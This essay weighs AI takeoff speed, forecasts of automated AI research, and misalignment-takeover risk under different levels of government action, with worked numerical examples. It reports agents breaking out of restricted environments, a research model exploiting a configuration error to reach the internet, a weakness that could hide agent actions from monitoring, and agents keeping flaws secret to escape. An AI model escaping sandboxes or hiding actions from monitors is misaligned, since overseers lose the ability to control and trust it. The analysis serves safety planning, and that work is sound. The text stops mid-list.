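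The model leaves out experiments, which need chips as well as researchers. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. Training a new system from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson conclude that researchers might get round both bottlenecks, for example by testing ideas on small models or improving an existing system instead of starting again. Neither approach is certain to work, and a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one.

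More chips would ease the shortage, but data centres take time to build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the median expert's forecast that the world's largest data centres will have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The institute surveyed its panel from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in Wave 4. The forecast implies growth of about 17% a year, though each gigawatt also supports more computing as chips improve.

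AI could eventually speed up the supply of chips too. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves only software from one in which it also improves chip technology, and from a "full-stack" loop in which it also expands chip production. The loops that involve hardware might start more gradually and still become very fast. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. Regulators would have few developers to deal with in a software explosion, but they could see little of it from outside because nobody would need to build a factory.

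Forecasters have greatly underestimated progress in algorithms before. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a "compute-centric" model of takeoff, which forecast AI progress from spending on computing power, the price of that power, and improvements in algorithms. According to a later assessment, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, this model and Cotra's similar forecast were both close on spending and prices, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was 200%. Over three years, algorithms would become about twice as efficient at the forecast rate and 27 times as efficient at the real rate.

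Davidson now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One of its later papers, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold gain might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones at 120 times human speed. The paper presents its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. A reader commented that the formal presentation could make crude guesses look like evidence. That is a fair worry, and after the error over algorithms, a funder should use such models to decide which takeoff speeds to prepare for, without treating any one model as a prediction.

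### Forecasts from late 2025 to November 2026

Wave 4 was an attempt to forecast this mechanism. One question covered the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was less dramatic than it looks, but the median expert's forecast for 2030 was still far too low. The top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by the end of 2030.

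The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts earlier. One of its milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. His co-authors had later medians, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who also gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

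In November the whole group brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it is a suitable starting point for a funder who wants to know what would happen if everyone carried on as now.

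Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3, AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2. But other methods give similar dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and doing the same with Anthropic's own data on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic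 or on METR's estimate, so they are less independent than they look.

The group has less evidence on takeoff speed than on arrival. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if the software feedback loop keeps accelerating. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI also goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would lengthen that year to about 18 months. By August, their estimate was 70–90%.

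A funder could reasonably plan for automated AI research at the level of top experts by 2028 and still take seriously the possibility of a five-year takeoff. Someone who accepts the November update but doubts that AI can overcome the shortage of experiments would hold both views. The slow and rapid scenarios in the Institute's Wave 9 can't settle how long takeoff would last, because they describe how capable AI is in 2030, not how quickly it improves after reaching expert level.

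### Preparing for a fast takeoff and responding to a slow one

Many people conclude that a fast takeoff favours technical work. Legislatures and diplomats need months or years to respond, so if AI goes from expert level to far beyond it in one year, the safety methods that exist at the start may be nearly all that anyone gets to use.

The same reasoning also favours some governance work. A regulator can act within days if it already has the power to halt a training run and a test for when to do so. Technical work can also come too late. If a research team starts studying a fault only when it appears, two new generations of AI may have replaced the faulty system before the team finishes writing up its results. A fast takeoff therefore favours preparation over reaction in both fields.

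| | Ready before takeoff | Begun in response to events |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Tested methods for monitoring AI systems that do research | Repairs to a fault that appears in the newest system |
| Governance | A legal power to stop training, with an agreed trigger | A law that legislators draft after an accident |

One prepared rule already exists in outline. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries. This rule therefore needs technical work too, because engineers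 have to work out what would count as good evidence before a regulator can insist on it.

Governance that responds to failures is more likely to work if takeoff is slow. People can see a system fail, find out why, and change the rules before a much more capable system exists. Campaigners can use each failure to win support for the next measure. A funder who expects a slow takeoff should pay for incident reporting, investigators, and staff who can turn findings into legislation. She can also hold some money back until she sees what goes wrong.

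But a slow takeoff gives more developers time to catch up, which makes it less likely that all of them will use a safety method. In a one-year takeoff, the leader might stay ahead throughout, in which case its caution would matter most.

Theft could remove that advantage of a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues warn in their November update that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. A funder who expects a fast takeoff should therefore value information security highly, because it is one of the few kinds of work that can keep the number of dangerous projects small when there is no time to negotiate with each of them.

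### If AI does most of the safety research

Automated AI research could also greatly speed up safety research. Greenblatt starts from a company with 30,000 expert-level AI systems running at 30 times human speed. If the company assigned a tenth of them to safety, they would do 7,500 researcher-years of thinking each month, which would take a human field of 1,000 people seven and a half years. If most safety research is going to happen this way, one extra month at that stage could be worth more than years of human research now, and a funder should pay for whatever makes that month more likely, which will often be governance work.

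The figure of 7,500 is too high because safety research needs experiments, and the AI systems would have to share chips with everyone else in the company. Even a tenth of that would add a lot to what people can do.

Trusting the work of AI researchers is a bigger difficulty, because people who rely on safety research that only looks sound are worse off than if they knew they had no solution. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher. They warn that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Early human research can make that outcome less likely by making AI researchers more trustworthy or by helping people check the AIs' work.

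Some made-up numbers illustrate how the two considerations trade off. Suppose that if the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy, the chance of a working safety method in time is 60%, or 70% with a delay. If they are untrustworthy, the chance is 10% with or without a delay. Suppose also that early human research would raise the chance that they are trustworthy by ten percentage points.

| Chance that AI researchers are trustworthy | Chance of a method at present | With the delay | With early human research |
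|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| 80% | 50% | 58% | 55% |

The delay is worth more to someone who already expects to trust the AI researchers, because the extra time is useful only if their work is sound. Someone who doubts they will be trustworthy should fund early research first. Early research is even more valuable if a company could also release a dangerous system because it believed unsound research.

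Some safety work is much easier to trust than the rest. OpenAI expects future models to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, according to a report on its Astra model by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). AI agents have already done some of this work. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

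Engineers can check such a result by trying the flaw, but nobody has a comparable check for an argument that a new training method will give a superintelligent system the right aims. Even in security, a search by AI agents can't prove that no flaws are left, and an agent that wanted to escape would have a reason to keep one secret. Expected AI labour should therefore affect which technical projects get money now, as well as how much they get. Projects are good candidates for postponement if AI could soon reproduce their results and people could easily check them. Research on how to check AI's work on questions without clear answers can't wait, because people need it before they hand the rest of the research to AI.

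### The delays that companies have made so far

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about automated AI research. They wrote that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that the world might need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

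The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, so the statement has support among the companies' leaders. It is also direct evidence on how to divide a budget, because the people who would have to carry out a slowdown think the world lacks both kinds of tool. A funder who paid for only one would not give anyone the option to slow down. In a personal comment, John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

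By September the heads of several rival companies were calling for a slowdown. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell that week. Martin thinks companies prefer "pacing" to a pause because they believe someone will eventually invent the technology, so the most they can do is slow progress enough to get safeguards ready.

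OpenAI had already slowed down on its own. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its safety framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen security and monitoring. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some of the work had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold.

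The third slowdown came after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its defences, and resumed on 1 October.

These pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay without a law or an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The pauses also show that setting a rule in advance helps. The framework behind the August slowdown dated from 2023, so OpenAI didn't have to invent a threshold during a crisis.

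The delays were short, though, and their effect on the pace of AI is unclear. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the August pause would affect later ones. Liu also reports that some people online suspected the pause was marketing or a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly, which outsiders could not check. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified this.

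The new monitoring may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less of that work. Engineers who reduced this extra computing would make the monitoring easier for OpenAI to keep and for its rivals to copy.

### The same six months in a fast takeoff and a slow one

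Suppose AI would take one year to go from expert level to far beyond it in a fast case, and five years in a slow case. In both cases, a coordinated halt at expert level adds six months, and researchers keep working during it. Suppose also that the chance that they still lack a safety method halves every two years. The chance of having a method after *T* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*T*/2).

| | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
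|---|---|---|
| Increase in available time | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a method without the delay | 29.3% | 82.3% |
| Chance of a method with the delay | 40.5% | 85.1% |
| Gain from the delay | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

The same six months is worth four times as much in the fast takeoff as in the slow one, where researchers would probably have found a method anyway.

The result depends on how hard the problem is. If the chance of still lacking a method halves only every twenty years, the delay adds 1.7 points in the fast takeoff and 1.4 in the slow one. A six-month delay then does little good in either case, and a funder would need to aim for a much longer halt. If AI systems doing the research are trustworthy and work three times as fast, the delay adds about 14 points in the fast takeoff and almost nothing in the slow one.

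Governments and companies also have to agree to the delay, which is harder when they have less time. Suppose the chance that they would agree is 20% in the fast takeoff and 60% in the slow one. The expected gains are then nearly equal, at 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points. Now suppose a funder can pay for preparations, such as inspection equipment and a draft agreement, that raise either chance of agreement by 30 percentage points. These preparations would raise the chance of finding a method by 3.4 points in the fast takeoff but only 0.8 in the slow one. Because they are more valuable in a fast takeoff, which also leaves less time to make them, a funder who thinks a one-year takeoff is likely should pay for them before it begins.

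A company that stops alone faces the opposite problem. If progress is steady, a rival that keeps going during a six-month pause gets halfway from expert level to far beyond it in the fast takeoff, but only a tenth of the way in the slow one. A leader with a three-month lead would lose it halfway through the pause and finish three months behind, which is a quarter of the takeoff in the fast case. If the rival is less careful, the pause could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

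## Comparing the risk at different levels of government involvement

A company acting alone can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, which may be a few months, while governments acting together might gain ten years. The probability of takeover depends heavily on which of these happens, so any single figure for it includes a guess about politics. Two forecasters might agree that the risk is 10% if the major governments cooperate and 50% if companies race. If one gives cooperation a 75% chance and the other gives it 25%, their overall figures are 20% and 40%. They disagree only about the chance of cooperation, so experiments on AI models wouldn't bring their figures together.

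A funder needs to know the risk under each kind of government response and, separately, how likely each response is.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will, which it labels plans A to E, although plan E is close to having no plan. Each level gives people a different lead time, which is the time they can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

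| Plan | Who has to be willing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | The major governments, which cooperate closely on a slow, controlled takeoff | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead and has developers spend it on safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead on misalignment | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power and little support from above | Very little |
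| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under plan A, about 45% under plan D and 75% under plan E. Moving from E to D therefore removes about 30 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the roughly 38 points between D and A. But plan D requires perhaps ten determined people in each company, while plan A requires an enforceable agreement between rival powers. Neither D nor E offers much lead time, so most of the reduction from E to D must come from having someone there to use known precautions.

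In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors revised these plans in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They presented the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. They kept the letters but changed some of the plans. In the new plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead. Plan C+ adds domestic regulation to plan C, plan D is a race in which developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and plan S is an indefinite halt.

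*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) relays six authors' comparison of plans. Eli Lifland, one of the six, estimated what would happen if people attempted each plan from early 2029. He measured takeoff from when AI automates coding to when it could take over. Five of the six, including Greenblatt, also gave odds that each plan will happen.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
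|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plans C and D differ by only about five weeks in takeoff length but by 15 points in risk, so here too Lifland must think that the risk depends on how developers use the time as well as how much they have. He said he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures but was confident that plan A is much better than plans B, C and D.

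Lifland and Greenblatt disagree about the risk under plan A. Lifland's estimate of 28% is four times Greenblatt's original 7%. By the summer of 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimate to about 19%, while leaving his estimate for plan D at about 45%. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cited a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under plan A. Even people who recommend an international slowdown therefore do not think it would guarantee safety.

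The column for a great future matters to a funder who cares about more than preventing takeover. Under plan A, Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The 30-point difference covers futures in which AI systems stay under control but things go badly or only moderately well. Plan B has a slightly lower takeover risk than C+ but no better chance of a great future, probably because of war and the concentration of power in one government. A funder who wants to prevent every existential catastrophe, and not only takeover, would therefore have little reason to rank B above C+.

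### Adding up the risk over the plans

The unconditional probability of takeover is an average of the risks under each plan, weighted by how likely the plans are:

Total risk = sum over all plans of P(plan) × P(takeover given that plan)

For the calculation below, the plans must not overlap and their probabilities must add up to 100%. It uses Lifland's risk estimates and round-number probabilities within the five authors' ranges. The last row covers everything else, such as an indefinite halt, and its 50% risk is a guess.

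| Plan | Chance of the plan | Risk under the plan | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| C+ | 15% | 55% | 8.3 points |
| C | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| D | 40% | 75% | 30.0 points |
| Anything else | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 60% |

Half of the total comes from plan D. Plan A contributes less than 3 points, partly because it is safer but mainly because it is unlikely.

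The authors' disagreement about politics changes the total risk by only 11 percentage points. The total is 56% if we use the highest probability any of the five gives to each of plans A to C and the lowest any gives to plan D. It is 67% if we use the lowest for A to C and the highest for D, leaving aside the chance that none of these plans happens. Replacing Lifland's estimate of 75% risk under plan D with Greenblatt's 45% has a similar effect, lowering the total in the table from 60% to 48%.

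These totals are all far above the 1% to 10% that the expert surveys implied. The authors worry about AI much more than most experts do, and they assume that someone must choose a plan by 2029, when they expect very capable AI to be close. A funder who finds them too gloomy could divide every risk by ten. Her total would be 6%, with half still coming from plan D. That makes sense only if she thinks the authors overstate the risk of every plan by the same factor. If she is more optimistic because she expects alignment to be easy, the race becomes much less dangerous, and there is less to gain by avoiding it.

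### Making a safer plan likelier or a likely plan safer

A funder can lower the total risk by making a safer plan more likely or by lowering the risk within a plan. On Greenblatt's original figures, moving five percentage points of probability from plan E to plan A cuts the total risk by 0.05 × (75 − 7) = 3.4 points. Cutting the risk by ten points within a plan with a 40% chance of happening lowers the total by 0.40 × 10 = 4 points. These reductions are so close that the choice depends on which change is easier to bring about.

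Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into plans C and D, and he stressed the role of the employees and leaders of AI companies. Plan A would prevent the most harm if it happened, but plan C or D is quite likely to happen, and under either one a few dozen people with access to the right computers could make a large difference.

This conclusion holds fairly well when the odds change. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk under plan D by ten percentage points. The table uses Lifland's gap of 47 points between the two plans to show how much probability campaigners would have to move from D to A to do as much good as the programme.

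| Chance of plan D | Reduction in total risk from the research | Shift from D to A with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 40% | 4.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 10.6 points |

If plan A now has a 10% chance, campaigners would have to nearly double it in the middle row's scenario. On Greenblatt's revised figures, the gap between plans D and A is only 26 points, and campaigners would have to move about 15 points of probability. His growing doubts about plan A therefore strengthen his case for working on the other plans.

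Ease is harder to judge, but the earlier assumption about odds allows a rough comparison. If one unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, a unit of research under plan D raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to 33%. Since plan D has a 40% chance of happening, that cuts the total risk by 3.3 percentage points. A unit of campaigning raises the chance of plan A from 10% to 14%, which cuts the total risk by 2 points if the whole increase comes from plan D's share. Research therefore reduces risk more per unit of effort, but the gap is small enough that a promising campaign that takes little effort could still be the better choice.

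Greater pessimism about alignment reverses the result. Someone who puts the risk at 95% under plan D and 50% under plan A would get 0.9 points from the unit of research and 1.9 from the unit of campaigning. Like the pessimists who favour a halt, she should campaign for plan A, even though she thinks it would still leave a 50% risk of catastrophe.

Plans C and D differ only in what a company's leaders decide, and persuading them to use a lead for safety work is governance, so work on these plans isn't all technical. Lifland's risk estimates for the two plans are 15 percentage points apart, so shifting five points of probability from D to C would reduce the risk by only 0.75 points. But a board or a group of employees might be able to shift twenty points at the leading company, which would reduce it by 3. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo preferred another intermediate step,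 in which the United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He preferred this partly because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. One of the rules he suggested would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

Research and campaigning also affect each other's value. If research cuts the risk under plan D from 75% to 65%, each point of probability that campaigners move from D to A prevents less harm than before. And if campaigners make plan A likely, research that is useful only in a race will probably go unused. Projects that help under several plans are much less likely to go unused. A project that cut the risk by ten points under each of C+, C and D would be useful in 70% of cases and lower the total risk by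 7 points, more than any other example here.

Governments are most likely to agree to a slowdown after clear evidence of danger, and that evidence would also make companies more careful. Some of the safety that forecasters associate with plan A may therefore come from these circumstances rather than from the plan itself. If so, a funder who brought about plan A in other circumstances would reduce the risk by less than the forecasts suggest. However, Greenblatt argues that even a partial or badly executed plan A would help, because much of the benefit comes from verification and transparency, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026).

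Plan B leaves less room for error. *AI 2040* warns that it could easily turn into sabotage without any slowdown, which would keep the dangers of a race while also bringing earlier conflict with China and more concentrated power. Campaigning for "more government involvement" in general could make that version more likely.

### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher considered the same choice in May 2025 and argued strongly for changing the plan. They described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rated how much of each major risk would remain in each case.

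| Scenario | What it needs in order to work | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Shared understanding of the danger, control over specialised chips, and monitoring that can detect violations | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races to control AI worldwide | A lasting lead, aligned systems, no war, no theft by terrorists, and no seizure of power at home | High | Low | High | High |
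| Light-Touch: companies carry on with little regulation | Defensive technology that keeps up with attackers, and governments that stay out | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold back for fear that rivals will attack their AI projects | Projects that rivals can see into and damage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher's National Project scenario resembles plan B, and their Light-Touch scenario resembles plan D. Lifland puts the risk 25 percentage points lower under plan B than under plan D, but Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control "high" in both scenarios. They expect neither companies nor a government in a race to solve alignment, and even a well-run project would have to turn its lead in AI into lasting control over every rival.

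The Threat of Sabotage scenario depends on security that is good enough to keep powerful AI out of the hands of terrorists, but poor enough for other countries to see what a project is doing and disrupt it. Both conditions roughly hold while training requires many thousands of advanced chips in one place. Barnett and Scher doubt that these conditions will last.

They also think Light-Touch is unstable, because governments will want more control once AI has obvious military value. If they are right, a funder shouldn't assume plan D will last. A race between companies could become a race between governments, and safety teams that had depended on a company's goodwill would then answer to a defence ministry.

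The favourable ratings for a halt assume that countries achieve one. Barnett and Scher don't estimate how likely that is, and they list "difficult to implement" first among its drawbacks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the conclusion that a halt is the only scenario without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A funder still needs to know how likely a halt is and how much her money would change that likelihood. Greenblatt's approach addresses both questions, but his takeover figures leave out war and authoritarian rule, which Barnett and Scher cover.

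Their most useful idea is to separate the ability to halt from the decision to halt. They call the ability an off switch, meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work on demand. People who doubt that misalignment is a serious danger might still want an off switch for terrorism or an international crisis, so building it should require less political will than using it.

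Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that an emergency will make the major governments want to stop, and that an off switch prepared in advance would raise their chance of succeeding from 30% to 80%. Building the off switch then adds ten percentage points to the chance of a working slowdown. If plan D would otherwise have happened in those cases, and the slowdown is as safe as Lifland's plan A, the total risk falls by 4.7 percentage points. If there is only a 5% chance that governments will ever want to stop, the risk falls by 1.2 points. The case for an off switch therefore still depends on a political forecast, but a much less demanding one than the case for campaigning to halt now.

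Much of that preparation is technical. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, and many of them concern chips, computer security and how to measure AI abilities.

### What an agreement between the United States and China would involve

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is a detailed example of the strongest kind of government involvement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would presumably cover a method for training powerful systems on a few ordinary computers, since inspectors could no longer find the systems by looking for large data centres. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

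*AI 2040* outlines how the two governments could check on each other without mutual trust. As Hamamoto describes it, companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth of AI chips first declare them, and inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power has accounted for its holdings. The countries pause new training in the meantime, but people can still use existing models. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

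Verification would be cheap compared with what companies spend on AI. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But governments that decided to stop in a crisis would not have time to develop all the devices. Some would take another year or two, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*.

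The two proposals differ on how long to wait. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. In *AI 2040*, the countries let AI improve slowly until it matches top human experts, pause there in 2035, and use those systems to work on alignment until 2040. Alexander gives several reasons for hurrying. Agreements break down, and he cites New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which ran into trouble in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country might use hidden chips to develop dangerous AI in secret, which the authors think would take more than ten years. He also shares the worry that better chips and algorithms will make any halt harder to enforce.

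The first reason is the easiest to quantify. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Figures like these strengthen the case for having alignment researchers ready when a halt begins. A funder who thinks no amount of research will succeed within a decade or two needs an agreement designed to last, and should probably spend more on maintaining it.

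Soares is also pessimistic about what research could achieve during an agreement. In comments that thezvi quotes, he doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who study alignment with the help of AI would probably reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development. An *AI 2040* author conceded in the AI Futures Project's online discussion that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

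In the same discussion, a reader criticised the plan's demand that companies publish nearly all their AI research, fearing that somebody would publish an algorithm so efficient that controls on data centres no longer mattered. The reader wanted penalties for sharing such work. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would keep the agreement stable if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself, which avoids that problem but requires governments to police what scientists study as well as what companies build.

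The harder objection concerns the bargain between the two countries. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites with links to the military, or how countries divide the gains. Friedman also says that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of *AI 2040* as evidence that plan A will happen, but it doesn't change the estimate of the risk under plan A. *AI 2040* itself gives the plan a low probability, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. The objection is a reason to lower P(A) in the sum over plans, and a funder could respond by paying people to work out terms that both governments might accept.

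### Comparing plans broadly before choosing one

Most safety plans follow a single path in detail. Dickens argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* that the field also needs plans that cover many paths, because a single path fails if any one of its conditions fails. He finds eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. Among other things, AI abilities must improve without sudden jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities in time, and Google must use enough of its computing power for alignment research even when other uses would be more profitable. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be 43%.

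A broad plan includes actions that depend on different conditions, so one can succeed where another fails. If three independent efforts each have a 40% chance of preventing catastrophe, there is a 78% chance that at least one works. Real efforts are rarely so independent. For example, a sudden jump in AI abilities could make a company's safety tests ineffective and also leave governments too little time to negotiate.

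Dickens calls Barnett and Scher's work the broadest published plan and reads it as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions is a poor guide to their combined probability. A plan with one condition that has a 5% chance of holding is much worse than Google's plan with eight conditions that each have a 90% chance. Dickens acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that the real aim is to maximize the joint probability. Whether a halt has the highest joint probability depends almost entirely on the chance of an agreement between the great powers, which Barnett and Scher don't give.

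His advice is more useful for choosing projects than for choosing a scenario. The largest differences are between the main branches, so he thinks comparing them roughly is more useful than working out one in detail. He would like governments to require AI companies to have a plan for each of several possible futures, including different takeoff speeds. He would also like companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails.

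A funder can apply the same test to a grant by asking what it would do under each plan, because a project that helps under one plan could make another more dangerous. Equipment that tracks AI chips is essential to a halt, and it could also help a government measure its lead or enforce domestic rules. Better security at AI companies protects the lead that plans B and C depend on, but security good enough to keep out foreign governments would also undermine the Threat of Sabotage, since rivals could no longer see or disrupt each other's work.

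## Judging whether governments will act and whether it helps

Estimating the probability of each plan means forecasting politics, and it is easy to wrongly imagine AI becoming steadily more dangerous while governments do nothing. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, called this mistake sleepwalk bias, the tendency to predict too often that others will sleepwalk into a disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Many forecasts of environmental ruin or exhausted resources also left out what people would do to prevent them.

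Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "There is a 30% chance of takeover" could be a prediction of what will happen, or a warning about what will happen unless someone acts. People expect someone to act, so a warning may not alarm them much, and forecasters who want action have a reason to phrase it as a prediction.

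A prediction that provokes action can make itself wrong. The Unfolding Atlas post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that in some cases no prediction can be accurate. Suppose governments act only if experts put the risk above 20%, and acting cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. If the experts announce 40%, governments act and the risk is 5%. If they announce 5%, governments do nothing and the risk is 40%. The post recommends conditional predictions instead. In this example, "40% without action, 5% with it" is correct whatever governments do.

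The opposite mistake is to assume that somebody competent will step in. Readers of Schubert's post gave examples of people failing to prevent disaster despite having time to act. Diplomats failed to prevent the First World War, although the crisis before it lasted over a month. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew didn't fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others expect. He may be right, but lists of examples can't show it. As one reader noted, that would take a representative sample of past warnings, and some of the disasters that people supposedly averted might not have happened anyway.

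After these comments Schubert added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't easily tell whether it is coming.
- Voters care more about other things.
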